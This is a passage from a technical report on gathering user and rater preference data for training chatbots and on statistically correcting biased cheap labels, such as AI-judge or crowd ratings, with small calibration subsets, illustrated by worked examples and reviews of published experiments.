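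Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives the fullest profile of voters. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, asks registered users of its own chat application to compare replies in the middle of their conversations. Of these users, 89% have a college degree, 58% are between 18 and 34, and 7% are 55 or older. The age skew matters because age made the largest difference to the rankings in HUMAINE. The users come from several continents. Those who made fewer than 20 comparisons each supplied 95% of the total, so a few very active users do not account for the skew towards young graduates.

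The French government's site, compar:IA, has collected more than 250,000 votes without asking voters for personal details. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) say in *compar:IA* that the site's visitors lean towards people already interested in AI, but the team can't measure this skew or correct it by weighting without those details. Prolific, which sells recruited panels as the alternative, makes a similar complaint about open voting sites on its page introducing *HUMAINE*, but offers no data there.

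Voters may also skim the replies. *RSI Arena* (2026), a small comparison site that ran online and at an AI conference, counted a vote only if the visitor had enough time to read both replies, and excluded browsers whose votes mostly failed this check. It rejected 23% of 1,685 votes. Yet voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one reply was plainly off-topic, so such obvious checks may miss people who read just enough to pass them.

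### Estimating how careful each user is

A company can't plant test questions in its users' own conversations. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes another way to check how careful users are when a chatbot shows them two replies and asks which is better. One reply comes from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Careful users should pick the stronger model's reply more often than careless users do.

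Let μ be the share of comparisons in which a careful user picks A, and η the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The user judges carefully with probability η and otherwise tosses a coin, so

$$P(\text{picks A}) = \eta\mu + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks A 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62% and a careless one 50%.

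With only a few dozen choices per user, chance makes these differences hard to measure. Cai and Li therefore use expectation–maximisation, which starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users and uses it to estimate how attentive each user is. It then revises the guess to fit these individual estimates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

Suppose the current guess is that 80% of users have an attentiveness of 0.98 and the rest have 0.2. If μ is 0.74, a user who picked A in 35 of 50 comparisons has about a 97% chance of being in the more attentive group, compared with 38% for a user who picked A 30 times.

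The choices alone are not enough to estimate μ. An attentive user with μ at 0.6 and a mostly careless one with μ at 1 would both pick A 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen comparisons.

They tested the method on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the careful choices, and the careless ones were random. They then used direct preference optimisation to train a model, either on all the choices or only on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original one.

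| Models that wrote the replies | μ | All users | Most attentive 80%, as estimated | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when one model was better than the other and did nothing when they were equal. To benefit from filtering, the company would therefore have to show some users replies from a model it knows to be worse.

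A more serious problem is that the method can mistake unusual taste for carelessness. Cai and Li assume that μ is the same for everyone, and each simulated user made 50 choices, so ranking users by attentiveness amounts to ranking them by how often they picked A. A careful user who prefers A's replies only 55% of the time, perhaps because A is too chatty, would look about 21% attentive, and the filter would probably remove them. Filtering therefore reduces measurement error but adds selection error. The simulation could not reveal the added error because it used the same reward model for every careful user. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users before estimating, which would help if the company can find the right groups.

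### Preferences in follow-up messages

Many users who never press a rating button still write "thank you" or "no, shorter". In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to turn such remarks into training pairs. They had GPT-4 search 148,715 conversations with ChatGPT for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, and it found at least one sign in about 12.8% of them. GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted and wrote a new reply to match. Each training pair marked this new reply as preferred and the reply that had annoyed the user as rejected.

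Models trained on these pairs improved, but much of the gain may have come from GPT-4's writing. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of how well models follow instructions, the small model Phi 3 rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. It reached 32.5% when trained instead on pairs from another set of prompts, for which GPT-4 wrote both replies and chose between them without user feedback. Llama 3 did two points better with the user-based pairs than with the others, and Qwen 2 did about one point worse. The prompts also differed, so these small gaps do not isolate the value of users' remarks.

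This kind of feedback is mostly negative. GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, and Shi and colleagues warn that their data may reflect a dissatisfied minority. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that positive remarks were rare, and describes such feedback in its title as noisy as a learning signal. The messages that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than others, perhaps because some users are pleased when a model complies with an offensive request.

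### What users know that raters do not

Users have a great advantage over hired raters because the question is their own. They know what they meant, whether the code ran and whether the letter sounds like them, while a paid rater has to guess. Han and colleagues add that expert annotators follow a company's guidelines, which may not match everyday users' priorities. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a related case against replacing users with an AI judge. Its researchers had a model revise replies using the user's feedback and, for comparison, using the conversation alone.

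No study matches the breadth of real use. Unpaid visitors to the public site compar:IA have written over 600,000 prompts, 89% of them in French, whereas French made up only 1.5% of one of the main earlier collections. But people visit such sites partly to test the models, and they leave out confidential work because the site may publish what they write. Feedback collected inside an ordinary chatbot also covers the medical worries and office documents that public sites miss.

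Reading follow-up messages can widen the group further. In Cider Chat, it could cover about 67% of conversations, compared with 2% for thumbs ratings. The remaining third contained only one message, and those users may have been satisfied or may have given up.

OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A company could use these ratings to choose which conversations to review carefully, even if it does not trust the ratings as a training signal.

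## How a calibration subset corrects a large dataset in theory

A company that carefully reviews a few of its rated conversations can use the results to correct the ratings it never checks. The reviewed conversations form a calibration subset, which can correct measurement error in the unchecked ratings but not selection error. Statisticians treat selection error separately, by reweighting, and each method has its own assumptions.

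### Reweighting people by known traits

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 35, but this half supplies 80% of the ratings. Among raters under 35, 70% prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, compared with 40% of older raters. The raw result is 64%. Giving each age group its true share of users produces

$$0.5 \times 70\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 55\%$$

To do this, the developer multiplies each rating by its group's share of users divided by its share of ratings, which is 0.625 for younger raters and 2.5 for older ones. Uneven weights reduce precision somewhat, because the result depends heavily on relatively few older raters. The usual approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this measure, 1,000 weighted ratings give about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones.

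The weights work only if, within each age group, people who rate have the same preferences as people who don't. If older users who dislike flattery rarely bother to rate, the true share among all older users could be 30% instead of 40%. The true overall figure would then be 50%, and the weighted figure would still be 5 points too high. The Census Bureau's vaccination survey, for example, was still off by 14 points after weighting for education. The developer also needs to have recorded the traits used for weighting, which compar:IA did not collect from its voters.

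A developer who lacks population figures for some trait can estimate them from a separate random sample. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) describes how to use such a sample even if nobody in it answered the question being studied. The developer learns from the volunteers how answers depend on traits, predicts an answer for each person in the random sample, and averages the predictions. This tends to work well if the traits predict the answers strongly. The "doubly robust" method also weights the volunteers, which keeps the result accurate if either the prediction model or the weighting model is wrong, but not if both are.

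Even ideal weights leave the individual ratings unchanged. If users of every age click on flattery that they would reject after careful thought, the reweighted data will be representative of their clicks but will still favor flattery.

### The prediction-powered estimator

To correct the labels themselves, the developer needs some items with both kinds of label. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed a general way to combine a small set of trusted measurements with a large set of machine predictions. They had in mind tasks such as counting spiral galaxies, but the method works for any cheap label, whether from a model, a crowd worker or a user.

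Let *Y* be the reference label and *F* the cheap label, each 1 if it favours the flattering answer and 0 if not. The calibration subset has *n* items and the large dataset has *N*. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar F_N - \bar F_n)$$

The developer subtracts the mean of the cheap labels on the subset from their mean on the large set, multiplies the difference by λ, and adds the result to the mean of the reference labels. λ sets how much the cheap labels count, and when it is zero they have no effect.

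The difference in brackets involves only cheap labels. If the subset and the large set are random draws from the same source, both means have the same expected value, however biased the cheap labels are. The difference is therefore zero on average, and adding any multiple of it leaves the expected result at the true mean of the reference labels:

$$E(\hat\theta) = E(Y) + \lambda\,[E(F) - E(F)] = E(Y)$$

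The difference is still useful because it shows whether the subset happens to be unusual. If flattery scores lower in the cheap labels on the subset than in those on the large set, the subset probably contains a smaller share of prompts on which people like flattery, so the reference labels are probably a little low too.

This argument holds even if the cheap labels are inaccurate, but the developer must produce them in the same way for both sets, with the same interface or the same version of an AI judge, and draw the items in both sets from the same population.

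Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that when λ is 1, the PPI formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976, and that the version with an adjustable λ is their generalised regression estimator. Survey statisticians call the whole arrangement a two-phase design, in which a large first sample gets a cheap measurement and a smaller second sample gets an expensive one.

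### A worked example

Suppose an AI judge compares a flattering and a frank answer to each of 10,000 prompts and favours the flattering one in 62% of cases. The developer draws another 400 prompts from the same source and has the AI judge label them too. Then 400 people, each working on one prompt, give a careful judgement. On these 400 prompts, the AI judge favours flattery in 60% of cases and the people in 48%. With λ at 1, the corrected figure is

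$$48\% + (62\% - 60\%) = 50\%$$

The developer can also do the same calculation by starting with the AI judge's figure of 62. The judge was 12 points too high on the subset, so the developer subtracts 12 and gets 50.

How precise this is depends on how often the two labels disagree on individual prompts. Suppose they disagree on 24%, or 96 of the 400. To produce the 12-point gap, the AI judge must have favoured flattery alone on 72 of these prompts and the person alone on 24. The difference *Y* − *F* is then −1, 0 or 1, with a mean of −0.12 and a variance of 0.24 − 0.12² = 0.226. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, follows from the variances of the two independent parts:

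$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-F)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.226}{400} + \frac{0.24}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.024$$

The corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The 400 reference labels alone would have given an estimate of 48% with a standard error of √(0.48 × 0.52 / 400), or 2.5 points, so the 10,000 extra labels reduced the standard error by a tenth of a point. If the extra labels had disagreed with the reference labels on only 13% of prompts, the standard error would have been 1.8 points.

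The formula changes slightly if the developer picks the 400 from the 10,000, because the two parts then share some data. Mozer points out that the difference is negligible when the large set is much larger than the subset.

### Choosing how much the cheap labels count

Setting λ to 1 can even do harm. In this example, if the labels disagreed on more than about 25% of prompts, the corrected figure would be less precise than the 400 reference labels alone, because the cheap labels would add more noise than they removed. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, introduced the adjustable λ to avoid this. For any λ, the variance of the estimate is

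$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,F) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}{N}$$

This is a parabola in λ, and its lowest point is at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,F)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(F)}$$

When the cheap and reference labels disagree on 24% of prompts, both favour flattery on 168 of the 400. The covariance is 0.42 − 0.48 × 0.60 = 0.132, so the best λ is 0.132 / (1.04 × 0.24), or about 0.53. The corrected figure becomes 49% and its standard error falls to 2.1 points. The table gives the results for three levels of disagreement, and its last column shows how many reference labels alone would give the same precision.

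| Labels disagree on | Standard error with λ = 1 | Best λ | Standard error with best λ | Worth in reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% of prompts | 1.8 points | 0.75 | 1.7 points | about 910 |
| 24% | 2.4 points | 0.53 | 2.1 points | about 555 |
| 35% | 2.9 points | 0.31 | 2.4 points | about 440 |

The gain from adding cheap labels depends on how well they track the reference labels from item to item. Their average bias doesn't matter, because the correction removes it. For example, an AI judge that scored flattery too high by the same number of points every time would be a perfect source of cheap labels. A judge whose scores were right on average would still be nearly useless if they agreed poorly with the reference labels on individual prompts.

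With the best λ and a very large *N*, the worth of the subset is about

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two labels. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, calculated the gain for 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census data on people's backgrounds to predict the answers. Conventional prediction models made the surveys worth about 7–12% more respondents for estimating averages, and language models less. A person's background says only so much about their opinions. A cheap judgement of the very answers that the reference judges see should usually track their labels better than that.

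More cheap labels would not help much in the example. With a million instead of 10,000, the standard error at the best λ would still be 2.1 points. The subset's size limits how far the error can fall, because some of the variation in the careful judgements can't be predicted from the cheap labels, and only more reference labels can average it out. With 1,600 reference labels, the standard error would fall to about 1.1 points.

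At a minute each, 10,000 cheap labels would take crowd workers more than 160 hours. If they differ from the reference labels on 24% of prompts, they save the developer about 155 reference labels, or roughly 16 hours of explained judgements at six minutes each. A developer who only wanted to know this one percentage would do better to spend all the time on reference labels. Prediction-powered estimation makes sense when the cheap labels already exist, cost almost nothing, or serve another purpose such as training.

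### Can a bad judge make the estimate worse?

*PPI++* promises confidence intervals that "always improve" on those from the reference labels alone, since a useless judge would simply get a λ near zero. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only when the subset is large. The developer has to estimate λ from the same few reference labels, and errors in λ add noise of their own. For normally distributed data, cheap labels improve the estimate only if their correlation with the reference labels exceeds

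$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

The threshold correlation is about 0.24 for 20 reference labels and 0.05 for 400. Yes-or-no labels follow a more complicated formula, but the example's correlation of 0.54 is so far above the threshold that a developer with 400 labels need not worry about falling below it. That becomes a concern if the developer splits the labels among 20 topics to correct each topic separately, which leaves only 20 labels per topic.

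If the developer uses the same labels to choose λ and calculate the estimate, the estimate is also slightly biased and its confidence interval can be too narrow, because the developer has picked the λ that makes the estimate look most precise on those particular labels. Mani and colleagues analyse a standard remedy called cross-fitting. The developer splits the subset in half, chooses λ on one half and calculates the estimate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Each λ is chosen from only half the labels, so the required correlation rises to 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.07 for 400.

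### Correcting with error rates instead

Another method starts from the two kinds of mistake that a judge can make. In the example, the AI judge favours flattery on 168 of the 192 prompts where people do, so its sensitivity is 87.5%. It favours frankness on 136 of the 208 prompts where people do, which makes its specificity 65.4%. If *p* is the judge's figure for the large set, the corrected share is

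$$\frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.62 + 0.654 - 1}{0.875 + 0.654 - 1} \approx 52\%$$

This is algebraically equivalent to the prediction-powered formula with λ set to one divided by the denominator. Here that makes λ about 1.9, far above the best value of 0.53, and the standard error is about 4 points instead of 2.1. The method is therefore a poor choice when the subset and the large set come from the same source.

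This correction is more useful when the right answers have changed but the judge's error rates have not. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used a version of it to count plankton in images from 2014, using labelled images from 2013, when the proportion of plankton to other matter was different. A developer could do the same if last year's prompts invited flattery more often than this year's, as long as the AI judge still makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before.

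*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calculates how large the calibration set must be before this correction reliably has less bias than the raw figure. If sensitivity and specificity both equal *q*, the required size is on the order of 2*q*/(2*q* − 1)², or about 3 items when both are 90% and 30 when both are 60%. These are minimums for reducing bias, and the margin of error at these sizes would still be very large.

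### The same correction in training

A developer usually wants to train a model, not to estimate a percentage. The correction carries over because training also minimises an average, the average penalty for predicting people's choices badly. Let *L* be this average penalty, or loss, for a reward model with parameters θ. The corrected loss, which Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic set out in general form, is

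$$L(\theta) = L^{\text{ref}}_n(\theta) + \lambda\,\big[L^{\text{cheap}}_N(\theta) - L^{\text{cheap}}_n(\theta)\big]$$

For a reward model, the penalty on the subset, computed with the reference labels, replaces the mean of those labels. The bracket is now the penalty on the large set minus the penalty on the subset, both computed with the cheap labels. For any fixed θ, these two penalties have the same expected value, so the bracket is again zero on average and the expected loss is the same as if every item had a reference label. The same is true of the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the parameters, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

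When λ is 1 and both labels for a pair in the subset agree, the two penalties cancel. Suppose the person chose the frank answer, the AI judge chose the flattering one, and the reward model scores the flattering one two points higher. The penalty is 2.13 using the person's label and 0.13 using the judge's, so the pair adds the difference of exactly 2, which equals the gap between the scores. Training can lower this by reducing the flattering answer's lead. Each such pair has a weight of 1/400, compared with 1/10,000 for a pair in the large set, so a single disagreement can affect training as much as 25 labels in the large set.

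The push also never fades, because the loss keeps falling as the frank answer's lead in score grows, whereas an ordinary pair stops influencing the model once the model predicts it well. A reward model flexible enough to memorise the 96 disputed pairs could reduce its loss without limit and learn little about flattery in general. The loss is unbiased at any fixed θ, but that does not guarantee that the θ with the lowest loss is a good one, so the developer still has to stop training early or limit the model in some other way.

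Several teams have adapted the correction to preference fine-tuning. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to direct preference optimisation and allow for different models having written the answers in the two datasets. A human-labelled pair counts four times as much if the model behind the large dataset is twice as likely to write each of the two answers as the model that wrote them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answers to the old one's by adding a weighted correction to a prediction. With enough data, their estimate is right if either the model of people's preferences or the model of how the old answers arose is correct. Both methods adjust for which answers people saw but not for who the people were.

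Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *ABC-Align* that the variance of the corrected gradient also has a floor. Unless the two labels' gradients are perfectly correlated, the variance cannot fall below a fixed multiple of 1/*n*, however many cheap labels the developer adds. Their method gets below this floor by accepting some of the cheap labels' bias.

### Calibrated by the wrong people

All of these guarantees concern the average reference label, so they are only as good as the people who supply it. Suppose the 400 careful judgements in the example come from students, who favour the flattering answer 8 points less often than the chatbot's users would under the same conditions. Writing *E*ₛ for an average over students, the expected estimate is

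$$E_S(Y) + \lambda\,[E(F) - E(F)] = E_S(Y)$$

The corrected figure is off by the full 8 points, whatever the value of λ. If the figure for students is 50%, the correct figure for users is 58%, which is outside the 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 55%. The AI judge's uncorrected 62% would have been closer. Recruiting more students would not reduce this error.

The large dataset cannot make up for an unrepresentative calibration subset, even if its cheap labels come from a perfect cross-section of users. The correction replaces the average of the cheap labels with the average of the reference labels, so the users' representativeness is lost. Wei and Zhu point out that in surveys, too, the method improves precision for a given target but cannot establish that the sample represents that target.

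Reweighting can help if the subset is unrepresentative in ways the developer has recorded. Wei and Zhu apply survey weights to the reference labels and the large dataset separately, so that both represent the same population. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues also allow the two datasets to contain different mixtures of cases, but assume that cases with the same recorded traits would get the same labels on average. This assumption fails if students judge differently from other people their age. A student sample may also contain nobody over 55, and reweighting cannot make up for a missing group.

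### One correction for two models

A subset drawn from the right people can still mislead if the developer applies one correction to models that need separate ones. Suppose people like models A and B equally well, at 50% each, but A flatters more, and the AI judge gives A 70% and B 54%. The judge's scores are 20 points too high for A and 4 points too high for B, or 12 on average. Subtracting 12 points from both gives A 58% and B 42%, which leaves A's false 16-point lead unchanged.

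Mozer shows that in experiments comparing two groups, the remaining bias equals the difference between the judge's average errors in the two groups. More reference labels do not reduce it. The developer has to estimate a separate correction for each model, so each model needs its own calibration subset of adequate size. The same applies to comparisons between groups of users, or between this month's version of a model and last month's if the new one has learned to score well with the judge.

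*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that, with Mistral Large as the judge, a shared correction substantially exaggerated the difference between two models on engineering questions. In other subjects the uncorrected comparison was accurate, but only because the judge happened to be wrong by similar amounts about both models, which nobody could have known without separate reference labels.

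### How to draw the subset

The main rule follows from a version of the estimator that treats each item separately. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, built their method, design-based supervised learning, around it. Let π be the probability that the developer picks an item for a reference label, and let *R* be 1 if they pick it and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, the corrected label is

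$$\tilde Y = F + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y - F)$$

Over many possible draws, *R* averages π, so *R*/π averages 1 and the corrected label averages *Y*. Suppose the developer picks 100 of 10,000 items at random, so π is 0.01, and the AI judge wrongly labels some items 1 that a person would label 0. The corrected label for such an item stays at 1 if the item isn't drawn and becomes 1 − 100 = −99 if it is. Among 100 such items, on average one gets −99 and the other 99 keep a 1, so the corrected labels average 0, the label a person would give.

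The developer must know π, which must be above zero for every item in the target but can differ between items. Suppose a tenth of the prompts are medical and the developer wants half of the 400 reference labels to cover them. The AI judge scores medical prompts 21 points too high and the rest 11 points too high, so its true average error is 0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 11 = 12 points. A simple average over the subset would give 16, because half of the subset is medical. Dividing each item's error by its π restores the original proportions and gives the right correction.

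Items that had no chance of selection are a worse problem, because weighting can't make up for their absence. A company that carefully reviews only conversations with a thumbs-down learns nothing about how often users approve of bad answers. Sampling from all rated conversations would still leave out the great majority, which have no rating. If the target is everything the chatbot writes, the company has to sample from all conversations, and it can use an AI judge for the cheap label where users left none.

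A reference label depends on both the item and the person, so each combination of the two needs a known chance of selection. The simplest way to do this is to draw people at random from the list of users, draw prompts at random from the log, and match them at random. If people picked the prompts that interested them, these probabilities would be unknown.

Some of the people drawn for the subset will decline to take part, so Meng's identity applies to the subset too, and any selection error in it carries over to the corrected figure. A developer can reduce this error by paying participants well, letting them take part from home, and following up with people who don't reply.

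The design effect applies to the subset too. If 20 people each judge 20 prompts, and the differences between a person's labels and the AI judge's have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. With λ at 1, this would raise the standard error in the example from 2.4 points to about 4.1. Many people should therefore give a few careful judgements each. They should not see the AI judge's label first, because it could anchor their own.

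### What counts as the reference?

A more basic objection is that the reference labels may be no more accurate than the cheap ones. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, explain that methods of this kind assume nothing about errors in the cheap labels, but in exchange assume that the careful labels are correct. That assumption is reasonable for counting galaxies or checking a medical fact, but much less obviously so for values.

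A laboratory session may change what a person thinks or says. Someone who has to explain aloud why they liked a compliment may talk themselves out of it, or may play it down so that the researcher doesn't think them vain. Having to give reasons also favours qualities that are easy to put into words, such as accuracy, over warmth or rhythm. If the session lowers approval of flattery by 5 points, the corrected figure includes that full 5-point shift, just as it included the students' 8 points. Apparently nobody has measured this effect for judgements of AI answers.

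The estimator returns the average of whatever the reference procedure produces, so it cannot show whether that procedure is the better guide. In the example, 62% is the rate from the AI judge's quick verdicts, and 50% is the estimated rate if people answered after a particular kind of session. Calling the difference "bias" assumes that the session is the better guide. There is a good case for this assumption when people would later regret their choice, as with flattery about a business plan. The case is weaker for someone who enjoys a friendly tone even after reflection, and who might feel obliged to play that down in a laboratory.

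Whether a judge's preference counts as a bias also depends on the human reference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method for removing an AI judge's preference for longer texts. The method helped when the human reference did not share that preference. But on a collection of news summaries, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, it reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 52% to 43%.

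Developers can test part of the objection. They could randomly assign people to explain their choices or just take their time, with or without a researcher present, then ask everyone again at home a month later. If the answers hardly differ between groups, the details of the session matter little. If people drift back to their first choice, the session probably changed their answers only temporarily. Calibrating on the later answers would take longer, but developers could better defend those answers as people's considered views.

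Egami and Shin propose doing without a reference altogether, by combining at least three imperfect measurements. A simplified case shows how this can work. Suppose three judges label the same items, each errs equally often in both directions, and their errors are independent. Let *a* be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1. Two judges with values *a* and *b* then agree on a share (1 + *ab*)/2 of the items. If the three pairs of judges agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the first judge's value is

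$$a = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

That judge is right 90% of the time, and the others 80% and 70%. These rates can be calculated without any correct labels. Egami and Shin's own method is more general. It allows error rates to differ by direction and by item, and judges to share a source of error as long as recorded features of the text, such as its length or difficulty, account for it.

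A developer could treat quick clicks, an AI judge and laboratory sessions as three such measurements, without taking any of them as the standard. The method works only if their errors are independent, and there is good reason to doubt that for feedback on AI answers. If hurried users, the AI judge and careful participants all overrate confidently written answers, their agreement makes each of them look more accurate than it is. Egami and Shin offer statistical checks for such shared errors, some of which need more than three measurements. For a question about taste, there may also be no true label, only different answers that people give in different circumstances.

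## Tests of hybrid designs: what has been corrected so far

Most experiments with such corrections have used an AI model to produce the cheap labels. In one field experiment, people produced them, and specialists had already established the right answers. This experiment is the most direct test of whether a calibration subset can correct a crowd's labels.

### Finding rare blood cells

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people label medical images in contests for small prizes. Participants looked for blasts, a cancerous kind of white blood cell, in microscope pictures. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company that makes the app.

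Only one picture in five showed a blast. People tend to overlook things that are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect, and asking more people may not help because they all lean the same way. In older laboratory data that the team reanalysed, students missed 51% of blasts when only 10% of the pictures showed one, and majority votes missed even more. If each person has a 40% chance of spotting a particular blast, the chance that at least two out of three will spot it is only

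$$0.4^3 + 3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 \approx 0.35$$

A third of the pictures in each contest had known answers. Participants got feedback on these, and their ranking depended on them. The same pictures served as a calibration subset for the rest. Half of the participants answered yes or no, and the others used a slider to give the probability of a blast. The team corrected each slider answer *p* to a new value *p′* with two numbers, α and β, fitted on the known answers:

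$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \alpha \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

A positive β moves every answer towards yes, and an α above 1 spreads the answers out. With α at 2 and β at 2.25, for example, 36% becomes 75%, while 10% hardly changes. The team first fitted this correction for each participant, then averaged nine corrected answers per picture and fitted it again to the averages. The table gives the results when 20% of the feedback pictures showed blasts.

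| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine yes-or-no votes | 28% | under 3% |
| Average of nine corrected slider answers | about 55% | under 3% |
| The same average, corrected again | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting each person's answers separately made the misses worse, probably because blasts are rare, so a well-calibrated person who is unsure should usually answer below 50%. If two people independently answer 35%, their combined evidence justifies about 54%, but their average is still 35%. In an example the team plotted, about three quarters of the pictures with averages between 29% and 43% showed blasts. The second correction raised those averages.

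The fairest baseline for the 9% miss rate is the 28% from yes-or-no votes, because the first correction had caused some of the 55%. Among 150 blasts, misses would fall from 42 to about 14. Part of this gain came from the slider, since its uncorrected averages missed far fewer blasts than the votes did. The team did not try the crowd-level correction on uncorrected slider answers, so the individual correction may be unnecessary.

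Participants also missed fewer blasts when half of the feedback pictures showed them, but they raised more false alarms. The feedback pictures then had a different mix from the pictures to be labelled, which breaks the rule that both sets should come from the same source. A correction fitted on the feedback pictures could make the odds of a blast four times too high. Even so, the labels with the crowd-level correction were the best calibrated in this condition too.

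Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels. In the 20% condition, the crowd-corrected labels produced the network with the fewest misses, but every network's probabilities were less accurate than those in its training labels. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a related network, trained on recalibrated crowd labels, that was right about 94% of the time but gave probabilities much less extreme than its accuracy warranted. The finished model therefore still needs to be checked, even when its training labels have been corrected.

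A few hundred known answers were enough to correct a bias that the whole crowd shared. For a question about values, a developer would have to fit the parameters α and β to careful judgements rather than known answers.

### AI labels with random errors

Xia and colleagues tested their correction for direct preference optimisation in February 2026. They took existing preference data, flipped 40% of the labels at random to simulate a poor AI judge, and restored the original labels for 20% of the pairs. In a further test, a small AI model supplied the cheap labels and a larger one supplied labels in place of people. Their labels matched on 62% of pairs.

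| Task | Win rate, uncorrected mixture | Win rate, corrected | Win rate, all reference labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summarising forum posts | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Answering users | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Answering users, with a small AI model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The last column suggests that a real judge's errors are harder to correct than random ones, although the win rates are not comparable between rows because the opponents and judges differ. Random flips make every preference look weaker without changing which answer wins on average, whereas a judge that favors flattery can make the wrong answer win.

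The comparison also lacks a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with restored labels, so it doesn't show whether the cheap labels helped at all. There is reason for doubt. If the labels are evenly balanced, 40% random flips leave a correlation of just 0.2 with the originals. By the formula for the worth of a calibration subset, the best possible correction would then make the reference labels worth only

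$$\frac{1}{1-0.2^2} \approx 1.04$$

times their number. Xia and colleagues also set λ to 1, where such noisy labels do harm. The variance of each corrected item is 0.40, compared with 0.25 for a reference label alone. These figures apply to estimating a percentage, and training a model is more complicated, but the restored labels alone might have done just as well.

Another of their experiments suggests that the reference labels should get more weight. It used their second method, which does not rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, and two AI models that agreed on 78% of pairs. The correction raised the win rate for summaries only from 77.6% to 79.0%. Giving the reference labels extra weight raised it to 82.4%, close to the 84.3% with reference labels throughout.

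### Real AI errors in judging images

In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) included the baseline that Xia and colleagues left out. They started with 5,000 pairs of generated images that people had compared, kept 1,250 of the human labels, and had the AI model Qwen label the other 3,750 pairs. Qwen agreed with people about 80% of the time. The table shows the results for two image generators on PickScore, a score from a model trained on people's choices between images.

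| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

As in design-based supervised learning, each disagreement between a person and Qwen exaggerates the training target. When people label one pair in four, the target is 4 instead of 1, or −3 instead of 0.

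When trained with corrected AI labels, both generators matched those trained on four times as many human labels. On a second dataset, quadrupling the human labels hardly raised the score, so there was almost no improvement for a correction to recover.

Labels from CLIP, an older model, matched people's only about half the time, no better than chance, yet Stable Diffusion 1.5 still reached 21.90 with them. Uninformative labels should not help, so some of the gain probably has another cause, perhaps the stronger push from exaggerated targets. Stable Diffusion XL gained nothing from CLIP's labels, as the theory predicts.

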